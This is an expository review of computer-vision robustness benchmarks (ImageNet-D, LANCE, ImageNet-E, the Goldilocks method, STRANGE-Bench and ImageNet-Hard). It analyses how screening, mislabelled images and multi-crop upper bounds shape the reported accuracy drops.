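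The pool may be easy because generated pictures of a class resemble one another more than photographs do. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on pictures from 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, then tested the classifiers on real photographs. They found that classifiers trained on pictures from newer generators were less accurate, and that newer generators produce a narrower range of attractive, typical-looking images. Stable Diffusion 2.1 is one of the older generators, so this explains its results only in part. But the finding casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' expectation that better generators will lead to more diverse and challenging tests.

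Another possible reason is that Stable Diffusion 2.1 encodes its prompts with a text encoder from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. CLIP may easily match a picture to the word "backpack" if the picture was generated to fit that encoder's representation of the word. Nobody has tested this explanation on the ImageNet-D pool. It would not apply to supervised models, and the published results don't include their accuracy on the unscreened pictures.

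### Photographs that passed the same screen

If selection accounts for the low scores, ordinary photographs selected by the same models should be just as hard. To check this, Zhang and colleagues collected the ImageNet photographs that all the filter models got wrong and tested three other models on them.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Screened ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
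| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

All three models did worse on the screened photographs than on the screened generated pictures. CLIP ViT-B/16 is 46 points less accurate on ImageNet-D than on the full set of ImageNet photographs, but 11 points more accurate on ImageNet-D than on the screened photographs.

Zhang and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same numbers: synthetic images are about as good as natural ones at finding failures that transfer to new models. They see this as an argument for the method, since generated images are cheaper to produce and easy to extend to new classes and backgrounds. The argument holds if the purpose is to find failures, but it doesn't support the idea that unusual backgrounds or materials are harder for models than ordinary photographs.

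Wrong labels complicate the comparison, because selecting images that models get wrong tends to select mislabelled ones. When Guo applied the four-model screen to relabelled ImageNet photographs, 41.4% of the photographs it selected had a wrong label. If the same share of the screened photographs in this comparison were mislabelled, and CLIP ViT-B/16 got none of those right, its accuracy on the correctly labelled ones would be 11.09 / 0.586, or about 19%. That is close to its 21.9% on ImageNet-D, so once label errors are removed, the screened photographs may be about as hard as the generated pictures, even without any deliberate change to the background or material.

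### Augmentation, pretraining and fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues also argue that ImageNet-D measures something that older benchmarks miss. They tested four versions of ResNet-50, each trained with a different method of data augmentation, which alters training images so that a model learns to handle more variation. All four methods reduced errors on ImageNet-C, an older test of noise, blur and similar corruptions, but none improved accuracy on ImageNet-D. DeepAugment lowered the ImageNet-C error score the most, from 81.74 to 70.31, but accuracy on ImageNet-D fell from 10.22% to 9.37%. The other three methods scored between 8.75% and 10.09% on ImageNet-D.

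Progress on ImageNet-C therefore does not guarantee progress on ImageNet-D. This is unsurprising for methods that mainly teach a model to ignore noise and blur. It is more surprising that one of the four methods, which trains on Stylized-ImageNet to make a model rely less on texture, also lowered the overall score slightly. However, all the tested models were ResNet-50s, and the screening had removed every picture that another ResNet-50 could recognise, so the test could easily miss an improvement that would show up on unscreened pictures with the same backgrounds and textures.

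ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was more accurate on all three parts of ImageNet-D after pretraining on ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of ImageNet. The gain was biggest on backgrounds. Changing only the architecture, from a vision transformer to ConvNeXt or to another transformer called Swin, improved accuracy on backgrounds but slightly reduced it on textures and materials.

The largest improvement came from training on generated pictures. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network that was not one of the filters, for ten more epochs, or passes through the training data. One version trained on the original ImageNet data plus 111,098 extra ImageNet photographs. Another trained on the original data plus the same number of "easy" generated pictures, which the filter models had classified correctly, with the same number per class.

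| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| Easy generated pictures | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Training on the easy generated images more than tripled the model's score on ImageNet-D, although none of them had passed the screen for images that models got wrong. Training on extra photographs of the same classes added less than two points, so the gain did not come just from more practice with those classes. Much of the original failure must therefore come from unfamiliarity with this kind of image rather than from any special difficulty in the individual test images.

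Zhang and colleagues emphasise the result on ObjectNet, where the model trained on generated pictures beat the one trained on extra photographs by 1.34 points. Because ObjectNet consists of real photographs, the model must have learned something that applies outside the generator's output. But its advantage on ImageNet-D was 17.46 points, so most of what it learned was specific to the generated pictures. The easy pictures came from the same generator as the test images and used the same lists of backgrounds, textures and materials. The model could have adapted to the look of Stable Diffusion's output, to the unusual combinations, or both. Training another copy on pictures from the same generator with only ordinary backgrounds and materials would help separate these effects.

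## Generated images with edited captions or unlikely companions

Other generated tests are designed to control what changes from one image to the next more closely than ImageNet-D does. LANCE and ImageNet-E, both from 2023, edit real photographs, so each test image has an original to compare it with. Two methods from November 2026 generate whole scenes instead. The Goldilocks method searches for the pictures on which a model does worst. STRANGE-Bench compares objects shown with usual and unusual companions, and keeps the pictures that models recognise.

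### Editing real photographs

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits photographs by changing their captions. Each photograph is captioned automatically, and a language model alters one element of the caption, such as the background, an adjective or a nearby object. A diffusion model then redraws the photograph to fit the new caption while keeping everything else as close to the original as possible. In one example, the huskies pulling a dog sled become schnauzers, and ResNet-50 no longer recognises the sled.

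The test covers 15 ImageNet classes for which models are known to rely heavily on context. Accuracy fell by 5.8 points for ResNet-50, 4.2 to 6.4 points for two newer supervised models and 8.0 points for CLIP. Redrawing the photographs with the diffusion model without any edit changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so redrawing alone explains little of the drop.

Wrong labels may account for more of the drop. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. One faulty edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". ResNet-50 scored about 80% on the originals, so if 5% of all the edited images no longer showed the labelled object, that would account for about 4 points of its 5.8-point drop.

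*ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this risk by keeping the object's original pixels when it edits the background. It starts from 4,352 photographs, mainly of animals, each with a mask marking the object, and includes 11 edited versions of each, or 47,872 images in total. For some versions, a diffusion model redrew only the area outside the mask, steering it towards a simpler or busier texture. Other versions shrink, move or rotate the object. The table gives the loss of top-1 accuracy in percentage points.

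| Edit | Seven supervised models (mean) | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion without steering (control) | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Simpler background | 6.2 | 11.6 |
| More complex background | 9.2 | 15.3 |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the image | 18.3 | 25.3 |

The paper's main result is the 9.2-point loss, which Li and colleagues attribute to sensitivity to the background. But simplifying the background also causes a 6.2-point loss, although it should make the object easier to spot. Most of the 9.2-point loss therefore comes from steering the background at all, regardless of direction. The original background may have been a useful cue, or the steered textures may look unnatural. The control involves no steering, so it cannot separate these explanations.

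### The Goldilocks method

Sivakumar and colleagues generate new pictures instead of editing old ones. They call their target the "Goldilocks zone": pictures that differ visibly from the original test set but still look like photographs, unlike the sketches and paintings in some older benchmarks. For classification, the method starts from a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly", so the original test photograph contributes only its class name. Each round has six steps:

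1. GPT-6 Luna, a language model, writes ten versions of the caption. Each adds another thing to the scene, changes a property of the object or changes the setting. The class name has to stay.
2. A second language model, Llama 3.1-8B, calculates the perplexity of each caption, and the method discards captions that score 80 or more.
3. The diffusion model SDXL generates one picture from each remaining caption.
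4. OWL-ViT, an object detector, looks for the labelled object, and the method discards pictures in which it finds none.
5. A filter model, usually ResNet-50, classifies the remaining pictures. The method selects the one with the highest loss, where the filter model gives the correct class the least probability.
6. The caption of that picture becomes the starting point for the next round, and all earlier additions stay in it.

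After three rounds, or "depth three", a caption has three additions. For a caption of N tokens (words or parts of words), perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the language model gives to each token after reading the previous ones. A perplexity of 80 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 80 equally likely tokens. The filter therefore removes garbled sentences, but a fluent sentence can still describe an impossible scene. One depth-three caption has the dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup and "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets".

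Across five classification datasets, accuracy was about 45 points lower on the generated pictures than on the real test images. On ImageNet classes, four classifiers, including ResNet-50, averaged 77.0% accuracy at depth one, 49.5% at depth two and 24.0% at depth three, so most of the decline comes from combining several additions.

The classifiers tested had between 25.6 million and 304 million parameters, and the results may not hold for models as large as Perception Encoder, which has 1.9 billion.

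Sivakumar and colleagues also tested eight multimodal language models on visual question answering, which means answering written questions about a picture. They used only questions whose answer is a physical object, so that the detector could check for it. Their filter model was a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. Accuracy fell by about 23 points on average and by up to 41.

### What the selection adds to the drop

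To test whether models fail because the pictures are synthetic, Sivakumar and colleagues generated pictures from the unedited captions. Accuracy on these was at most about 1% lower than on real photographs, and sometimes higher. This agrees with ImageNet-D, where, before the screening, CLIP recognised generated pictures more often than photographs.

But the paper does not say that this control kept only the hardest pictures. Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of plain generated pictures, and five pictures of each object reach the last step. If the errors are independent, the model gets at least one of the five wrong for 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of objects. Keeping only the hardest picture of each object would then reduce its accuracy from 90% to about 59%, even with nothing added to the captions. For models other than the filter, the reduction would depend on how many errors they share with it. A fairer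 control would generate several plain pictures of each object and select the hardest in the same way.

Selection probably does not fully explain why the Goldilocks pictures are hard. Sivakumar and colleagues applied the same kind of selection to LANCE, keeping the edit with the highest loss, and models still did much better on those images than on Goldilocks pictures at depth three. Certain additions were also hard for many models. For 569 images, the version with a hot-air balloon was the hardest for all six filter models. Three zero-shot models that had not served as filters were 11.9 points less accurate on these balloon versions than on other versions of the same source image at the same depth.

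ImageNet has a balloon class, so a picture of a dragonfly and a balloon has two reasonable answers, but only "dragonfly" counts as correct. Sivakumar and colleagues tested the three kinds of addition separately. Adding another object to the scene lowered accuracy almost as much as all three kinds together, while changes to the setting or the original object's properties had smaller effects. Some of the answers counted as errors may therefore correctly name the added object.

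A human check could have measured this. Seven people looked at 699 generated pictures and chose whether each showed the labelled object, the object the model had named, both or neither. Sivakumar and colleagues report only how these answers compare with the detector's decisions:

- People and the detector agreed on 521 pictures.
- The detector rejected 99 pictures that did contain the labelled object.
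- The detector passed 79 pictures that did not contain it.

The paper gives 84% as the detector's precision in one place and its recall in another. Depending on which is right, between 13% and 16% of the pictures the detector passed did not show the labelled object.

The share could be much higher among the pictures in the final test. The 699 came from a version of the process without the detector, and the study did not measure the error rate among the hardest pictures, which were the ones selected. Selecting for high loss favours such mistakes, as the four-model screen did with mislabelled photographs. If five pictures pass the detector and each has a 15% chance of lacking the object, there is a 56% chance that at least one lacks it. The method also adds to every caption in each round, which gives the image generator more chances to leave the object out.

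### Typicality bias and how STRANGE-Bench measures it

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, study one kind of context: the other objects in the picture. They use the term typicality bias for a model's tendency to recognise an object by its usual companions instead of its own appearance. To measure how usual a pair of objects is, they count how often the two appear together in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. They convert the counts into normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

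NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))] / (−ln p(a, b))

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain object a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The result is 0 if the objects appear together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they always appear together, and −1 if they never do. Dividing by −ln p(a, b) makes scores for rare and common objects comparable.

Their example is a toaster, which often appears with a microwave, rarely with a car and never with a giraffe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 100,000 images contain a toaster, 1,600 a microwave and 12,000 a car:

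| Pair | Images expected by chance | Images with both | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster and microwave | 3.2 | 80 | 0.45 |
| Toaster and car | 24 | 2 | −0.23 |
| Toaster and giraffe | more than 0 | 0 | −1 |

Gairola and colleagues first used NPMI to sort real COCO photographs. For each kind of object, they classed the 20% of its companions with the highest scores as typical and the 20% with the lowest scores as atypical. They kept only photographs that contained companions from just one of these groups, which left 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs.

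STRANGE-Bench uses 5,523 generated scenes because real photographs cannot show pairs of objects that never occur together. Each scene has a main object and up to five companions, which are either all typical or all atypical. When the main object is alone, only the background varies. Further scenes use companions that never appear with the main object in COCO's training photographs.

A language model or a simple layout program arranges the objects, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large renders the scene from a caption. The process discards a scene if a segmentation model cannot find every requested object. Two further checks remove or mask unrequested objects. The benchmark includes 44.6% of the rendered scenes.

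None of these steps selects scenes because a model got them wrong. If anything, the checks favour scenes whose objects are easy to detect. Typical and atypical scenes with the same number of companions also match closely in object size and position.

### Gaps on photographs and on generated scenes

On the COCO photographs, all five model families did worse when objects had atypical companions, by 5.4 to 11.0 points. The table compares five models on photographs and on scenes with zero to four companions. Average precision is higher when a model ranks correct answers above wrong ones. F1 combines the share of objects that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Gaps are strictly comparable only within a row.

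| Model | Measure | Gap on COCO photographs | Gap on STRANGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO with ResNet-50 (object detector) | Average precision | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| Grounding DINO (detector that takes text prompts) | Average precision | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Average precision | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Average precision | 11.0 | 14.7 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B, linear probing | F1 | 8.6 | 23.9 |

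The generated scenes widen the gap for the three models that classify whole images, but not for the two detectors. Detectors must locate each object, which may make them less dependent on the rest of the scene. Grounding DINO also has an advantage because Gairola and colleagues used it to reject scenes with unrequested objects. This removed many scenes in which it would have reported an extra object.

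A DINOv3 model fine-tuned on COCO shows the clearest pattern. As the number of companions rises from zero to four, its F1 score falls from 91.3 to 88.6 when they are typical and from 92.0 to 48.0 when they are atypical. Part of the larger fall may reflect lower confidence rather than a complete failure to recognise objects, since an object counts as found only if the model scores it at least 0.5. The measure used for CLIP has no such threshold, and CLIP's gap also grows with the number of companions.

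The size of the gap on real photographs is less certain. For Co-DINO, it is 9.2 points when the companions come from the top and bottom fifths, but 4.9 when they come from the top and bottom tenths, which differ more in typicality. With so few atypical photographs, some of this variation is probably noise. The photographs may also differ in lighting, clutter or object size. But Co-DINO's gap remained positive at all five cut-offs tested, and every model still had a gap when Gairola and colleagues defined typical pairs using another dataset, Objects365.

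Among models of the same size, those trained on more data have larger gaps on the generated scenes. The gap rises from 10.8 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, to 14.7 for OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion. It also rises across three generations of DINO, from 19.3 to 21.5 to 23.9. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not prove that extra data increases the bias, but it gives no sign that more web data removes it.

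Larger models trained on the same data did better. The gap fell from 16.5 points for the smallest OpenCLIP model tested to 11.0 for the largest, and from 28.1 to 19.8 for DINOv3.

### Checks for rendering artefacts

An image generator may draw a giraffe beside a toaster less well than a toaster beside a microwave. If so, the gap in model performance between the two kinds of scene would reflect image quality. Gairola and colleagues tested this in studies where raters did not know which group a scene came from.

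In one study, people listed every kind of object they could identify in 200 scenes, without being told the main object. Half of the scenes showed the main object alone, and half showed it with other objects that never appear beside it in COCO. This test is harder than the one for ImageNet-D, where workers only had to confirm a suggested class.

| Viewer | Main object alone | With never-seen companions |
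|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned on COCO | 98.0% | 67.0% |

The objects were therefore clear enough for people, so the model's 31-point drop must have another cause. The two groups also differ in the number of objects, but extra objects alone are unlikely to explain the drop, since typical companions barely affect the model's F1 score.

In another study, raters judged 330 scenes on four quality criteria. The pass rates of typical and atypical scenes with the same number of companions differed by an average of 2.2 points. Both studies used an earlier version of the benchmark with less thorough checks, so the released scenes should be at least as clean.

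A training experiment also makes it unlikely that the gap comes mainly from the synthetic look of the scenes. DINOv3 fine-tuned with ordinary augmentation has a 22.2-point gap on STRANGE-Bench. Pasting cut-outs of real objects from other photographs into its training photographs reduced the gap to 4.3 points. This showed the model more varied combinations of objects, but no generated images. The same change reduced the gap on real COCO photographs from 5.5 points to 3.7.

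The size of the gap still depends on the image generator. Gairola and colleagues rendered some captions again with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a smaller model. For scenes with three companions, Co-DINO's gap rose from 7.6 to 10.6 points, while Grounding DINO's fell from 3.6 to 1.8. Exact figures from STRANGE-Bench therefore apply to images from one generator.

### Causal claims about context

The Goldilocks method provides the weakest evidence that context causes errors, because the selected pictures differ from the plain ones not only in context but also in the number of possible answers and probably the share of wrong labels. It works better for finding possible failures, which people can then check.

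STRANGE-Bench gives stronger evidence that unlikely companions make objects harder for models to recognise. It keeps scenes whether or not models recognise them, and people can still identify the objects when their companions are unlikely. But its typical and atypical scenes are separate pictures containing different objects, so the comparison depends on averages over many scenes. Most of the published scores also count every object in the scene, including the companions, some of which may be harder to recognise in any setting.

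ImageNet-E compares backgrounds more tightly, because the same animal appears in the original and the edited picture. However, it varies how busy the background is, not how often that kind of background occurs with the animal. A more direct test of typicality would combine the two designs by keeping one object's pixels fixed and replacing only its companion. It would choose the replacements by NPMI and match them for how easily models recognise them on their own.

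## ImageNet-Hard: images from older test sets that CLIP never classified correctly

Unlike the generated tests, ImageNet-Hard consists of existing images, 10,980 in all, which Taesiri and colleagues collected from ImageNet and the older hard-image tests. They kept an image only if CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified it in all 324 ways of resizing and cropping they tried. They did this to rule out a common cause of error, an object that is too small or too close to the edge of the picture.

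### Classifying 324 crops of each image

Software usually prepares a picture for an ImageNet classifier by shrinking its shorter side to 256 pixels and cropping out the central 224 × 224 square. Taesiri and colleagues suspected that classifiers had improved largely by locating the right region of this square, and less by representing the object in it better. To test this, they chose which region of each picture the models saw.

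They resized each image to 36 scales, with the shorter side between 10 and 1,024 pixels. At each scale they divided the image into a 3 × 3 grid and cut a 224-pixel square around the centre of each cell, padding it where it extended past the edge. This gives 36 × 9 = 324 crops per image. They counted an image as solvable if the model classified at least one crop correctly, and called the share of solvable images the upper-bound accuracy.

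The table shows three of the six models tested. Each cell gives the percentage of images classified correctly with one standard crop, then the percentage classified correctly with at least one of the 324 crops. On ImageNet, an answer counts as correct if it matches the original label or a class accepted in ReaL, an earlier project in which people rechecked the validation images.

| Test set | AlexNet | ViT-B/32 (supervised) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Random baseline, 324 crops |
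|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.76 → 93.48 | 82.59 → 98.91 | 81.95 → 98.80 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet-A | 1.75 → 42.23 | 9.64 → 78.03 | 71.28 → 98.45 | 100 |
| ImageNet-R | 21.10 → 55.52 | 41.29 → 75.58 | 87.74 → 99.20 | 100 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 10.05 → 29.53 | 26.83 → 55.99 | 58.23 → 89.00 | 32.4 |
| ObjectNet | 14.23 → 59.65 | 30.89 → 79.28 | 66.32 → 93.13 | 100 |

The best ImageNet-trained model, ViT-B/32, reached 98.91% on ImageNet, and even AlexNet, from 2012, passed 93%. The ImageNet-trained models all misclassified the same 0.39% of the images, about 200, in every crop. Some of these images were too dark or blurred to recognize. Others showed an object in a rare form, an illusion such as a shadow that looks like a staircase, or several objects that were not all labeled. On the other test sets, the ImageNet-trained models stayed below 80%, while CLIP reached 98.45% on ImageNet-A.

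### Luck and hindsight in the upper bound

These figures are much less impressive than they look, because each model had 324 chances per image. A program that ignored the picture and guessed a different class each time would name the correct one of 1,000 classes for 324 / 1,000 = 32.4% of images. With the 200 classes of ImageNet-A, it would name every class and score 100%. If it guessed at random each time, with repeats allowed, it would still succeed on 1 − (199/200)³²⁴ ≈ 80% of images.

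Unlike the random baseline, real models repeat answers because their crops overlap, which is why AlexNet scores 42% on ImageNet-A and not 100%. The baseline therefore does not measure how many images a model solved by luck, but it does mean that a score of 98.45% alone does not prove that CLIP recognized the images.

Taesiri and colleagues addressed this by cutting the number of crops to 36. They chose the crops separately for each model and test set, each time adding the one that solved the most remaining images. CLIP still reached 97.16% on ImageNet-A, while the random baseline fell to 18%, so blind guessing cannot explain CLIP's result.

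Informed guessing might explain part of it. A model that gives similar scores to a few classes will probably predict each of them on at least one crop. Guo found evidence for this in ImageNet images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified in the standard central crop. The model predicted the labelled class on at least one crop for 91% of the images with a valid label, and for 75% of those whose label named something that was not in the picture. The latter 75% count as solved because the prediction matches the incorrect label.

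Reaching the upper bound also requires knowing the correct label in order to pick the right crop. Without it, most of the gain disappears. On the original ImageNet labels, ViT-B/32 scores 75.75% with one crop and has an upper bound of 97.19%, but averaging its outputs over the zoomed-in crops gave only 79.31%. For CLIP, the same averaging lowered accuracy slightly, from 75.03% to 74.45%.

A more elaborate attempt also gained little. Taesiri and colleagues modified MEMO, which briefly retrains a model on altered copies of each test image, to use random zoomed-in crops as the copies. Across three ResNet-50 models and five test sets, mean accuracy rose from 36.75% to 39.54%, compared with 39.26% for MEMO's usual alterations.

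Studies that crop to the labelled object give clearer evidence that framing matters, because they don't give the model hundreds of tries. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that classifying only the object's bounding box, the smallest rectangle around it, improved accuracy on ObjectNet by about 20 to 30% across the tested models. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. Models still did worse on the cropped ObjectNet images than on ImageNet.

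Very tight crops reduce accuracy, however, because an object's immediate surroundings help models recognise it. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), researchers cut 96,051 object crops from ImageNet's validation images. Widening the crops until they almost touched a neighbouring object improved accuracy by about 10%.

### Centre bias in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

Taesiri and colleagues also calculated the upper bound separately for each of the nine grid positions. The central position was best on every test set. ResNet-50's worst position was only about 1 to 5 points lower on most of them, but about 25 points lower on ImageNet-A and 23 on ObjectNet. In those two sets, the object tends to be in the middle of the picture. For ObjectNet, Taesiri and colleagues attribute this to the long, narrow shape of smartphone photographs.

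A model can exploit this bias without recognising objects any better. Enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and keeping its centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. Part of that rise occurred because ImageNet-A was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassified, so almost any new framing could only help it. But zooming to the centre also helped the other ImageNet-trained models, which were not used to select the images.

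Zooming to the centre enlarges the object and removes its surroundings, and either change could cause the improvement. Ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects in ImageNet-A for *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), which grouped the resulting 7,373 crops by size to separate the two effects. Clutter is a plausible cause because an object detector found more objects per image in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet than in ImageNet.

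Unlike the other models, CLIP lost accuracy on both sets whether Taesiri and colleagues zoomed in or out from the standard scale. They suggest that CLIP already focuses on the relevant region, though it may instead need more background than the other models. Either way, when an ImageNet-trained model improves on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, it may have become better at ignoring the edges of the picture rather than at recognising odd forms or poses.

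### From 13,925 candidates to 10,980 images

CLIP could correctly classify nearly every image in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R when given the right crop, so Taesiri and colleagues built a new test from images it got wrong with every crop. To find them, they ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on all 324 crops of each image in six collections: ImageNet with the ReaL labels, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

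The seventh source was ImageNet-C, the set of artificially corrupted photographs. Its published images are cropped to 224 pixels, which sometimes cuts out the object, so Taesiri and colleagues reapplied the corruptions to the full photographs. They chose six types that were especially hard for CLIP (impulse noise, frost, fog, snow, brightness and zoom blur) and screened each resulting set in the same way.

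| Step | Images removed | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP fails in all 324 crops | – | 13,925 |
| Inspection for hopeless cases, such as an all-black "great white shark" | 295 | 13,630 |
| Human votes on doubtful labels | 2,280 | 11,350 |
| Removal of near-duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" | 370 | 10,980 |

The first author looked through every image and flagged 3,133 with doubtful labels. Three students judged all of these, and 38 others judged 50 each. A flagged image stayed if all three students accepted its label, or if two did and so did everyone in the larger group who judged it.

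The voters rejected almost three quarters of the flagged images and kept 853. At least 92% of the final benchmark therefore never went to a vote and depends on one person's inspection. Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty, and later independent audits found considerably more.

Some sources contribute far more images than others. The table shows CLIP's failure rate on each source and a breakdown by source of 600 images that Guo drew at random from the finished benchmark.

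| Source | Images CLIP failed in all 324 crops | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original photographs | 1.2% | 54%, together with corrupted photographs |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 11.0% | 30% |
| ObjectNet | 6.9% | 13% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.8% | 1% |
| ImageNet-A | 1.6% | 1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | not published | 1% |

Most of the benchmark's 5,890 images from ImageNet must be corrupted pictures, since 1.2% of the 50,000 validation photographs is only about 600. This is hard to reconcile with Guo's count of 4,551 unchanged copies. The discrepancy probably arises because Guo identified copies by comparing thumbnails of 32 × 32 pixels, in which altered brightness or fine noise may hardly show.

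Each corrupted set went through the screen separately, so one photograph can appear up to seven times, once clean and once for each corruption. If its label is wrong, the same error can count seven times.

### Scores at launch

In 2023, Taesiri and colleagues tested models on the finished benchmark, using one standard crop per image. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent. The ImageNet scores of the OpenCLIP models come from Guo's later tests.

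| Model | Answer method | Input size (pixels) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Supervised | 224 | 56.16 | 7.34 |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 224 | 75.75 | 14.74 |
| ViT-B/32 | Supervised | 224 | 75.75 | 18.52 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Supervised | 800 | 88.40 | 39.00 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot | 224 | 75.03 | 1.86 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-2B) | Zero-shot | 224 | 66.4 | 6.13 |
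| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | Zero-shot | 224 | 75.3 | 10.13 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG-14 (LAION-2B) | Zero-shot | 224 | 80.1 | 15.93 |

CLIP scored only 1.86% because the benchmark was built from images it had never classified correctly. The score is above zero probably because the final test prepared the images slightly differently. All 68 OpenCLIP models scored below 16%. EfficientNet-L2 was far ahead of the rest, and the best of the 103 classifiers that Guo tested in 2026 scored only a little higher than it, at 42.2%.

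#### High-resolution supervised models

Taesiri and colleagues noticed that models that take larger images tended to score higher. EfficientNet-B0 scored 16.57% at 224 pixels, EfficientNet-B7 23.20% at 600 and EfficientNet-L2 39.00% at 800. Larger images keep detail that is lost at 224 pixels, which could help models recognize small objects or tell similar classes apart.

But these models also differ in size, and EfficientNet-L2 was trained on a large collection of unlabelled images as well as on ImageNet. A second version of CLIP ViT-L/14, with 336-pixel inputs, scored 2.02%. This shows that higher resolution alone does not undo the effect of the filtering, but it is only weak evidence against resolution as an explanation, because the model is so closely related to the one used as the filter. To isolate the effect of resolution, researchers would have to train the same network on the same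 data at several input sizes.

#### CLIP's relatives

AlexNet is about 10 points worse than OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, yet slightly better on ImageNet-Hard. The simplest explanation is that ImageNet-Hard was built from images CLIP got wrong, and models trained in a similar way share more of its errors. Earlier research makes this plausible. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two different architectures trained on ImageNet agreed more closely in their errors than two copies of ResNet-50 trained on very different pictures. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) found that models trained with different methods and data learn features that only partly overlap. A weak supervised model can therefore recognise some things that CLIP and similar models miss.

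The scores of OpenCLIP models also depend on their training data. Three of them have the same ViT-L/14 architecture as the CLIP model used as the filter. The one trained on LAION-400M scored about 9%, the one trained on LAION-2B scored 10.13%, and the one trained on DataComp, a filtered collection of web images, scored 15.60%.

Another possible reason is that supervised models have learned ImageNet's labelling habits, including its mistakes, while a zero-shot model has only the class names. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) gives some idea of how much those habits lower a zero-shot model's score. The 336-pixel CLIP model scored 77.01% with the original validation labels and 87.10% on a cleaned version. The wording of class names also strongly affects the accuracy of zero-shot models. Supervised models may gain from cleaner labels too, so this comparison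 does not show how much of their lead comes from familiarity with ImageNet.

With the original labels, Guo found that the zero-shot models' average effective robustness was −12.5 points on the images from ImageNet but +6.5 points on those from other sources. These models, which are related to CLIP, kept an advantage on sketches and ObjectNet photographs even though those images were included because CLIP had misclassified them. Their poor overall result comes from the ImageNet images, where errors they share with CLIP and faulty labels could both be responsible.

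### Related and distant errors

Taesiri and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort EfficientNet-L2's errors. For each error, they gave it the correct label and the predicted label and asked whether the confusion was plausible. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified 39.4% of the errors as confusions between related classes, such as a bucket and a barrel, and the other 60.6% as confusions between distant ones, such as a cloak and a jigsaw puzzle.

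Taesiri and colleagues link the distant errors to abstract images and to objects in unusual poses or forms. The method cannot establish this, because GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted the errors using only the two class names, not the images. If a photograph shows a cloak next to a jigsaw puzzle, or if its label is wrong, a reasonable prediction can be counted as a distant error. Errors between related classes are also ambiguous, and the team suspects that some reflect debatable labels that only a specialist could settle. Sorting EfficientNet-L2's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs the same way would at least show whether distant errors are unusually common on ImageNet-Hard.

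### A failed attempt to help by upscaling

Taesiri and colleagues also tested whether the images were hard because they lacked detail. They enlarged every picture to 4K resolution with GigaGAN, a generative model that adds plausible texture, then shrank it to each classifier's input size. All 12 classifiers tested were less accurate on the resulting images.

Taesiri and colleagues describe the losses as slight, which is true of ResNet-50 (0.81 points) and ViT-B/32 (0.40 points), but EfficientNet-L2 fell from 39.00% to 28.42%, losing more than a quarter of its correct answers. Its loss may be larger because its 800-pixel inputs retain more of the upscaler's invented texture than 224-pixel inputs do. Input size cannot be the only reason, since EfficientNet-B0 lost 3.63 points at 224 pixels. The experiment shows only that this way of filling in detail lowered accuracy. Missing detail could still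 be a cause of failure, because an upscaler cannot restore information that the original picture never contained.

### What a merged score can diagnose

An image in ImageNet-Hard is unlikely to be there just because CLIP saw the object at the wrong size. When Guo applied the same screening rule to ImageNet's validation set, almost no correctly labelled pictures of small objects passed it.

The overall score doesn't distinguish between the remaining causes of failure, which include fog, sparse line drawings, odd viewpoints, second objects and wrong labels. It can also hide opposite results. The zero-shot models' slightly negative effective robustness on the whole benchmark combines a large deficit on ImageNet pictures with a clear advantage on everything else.

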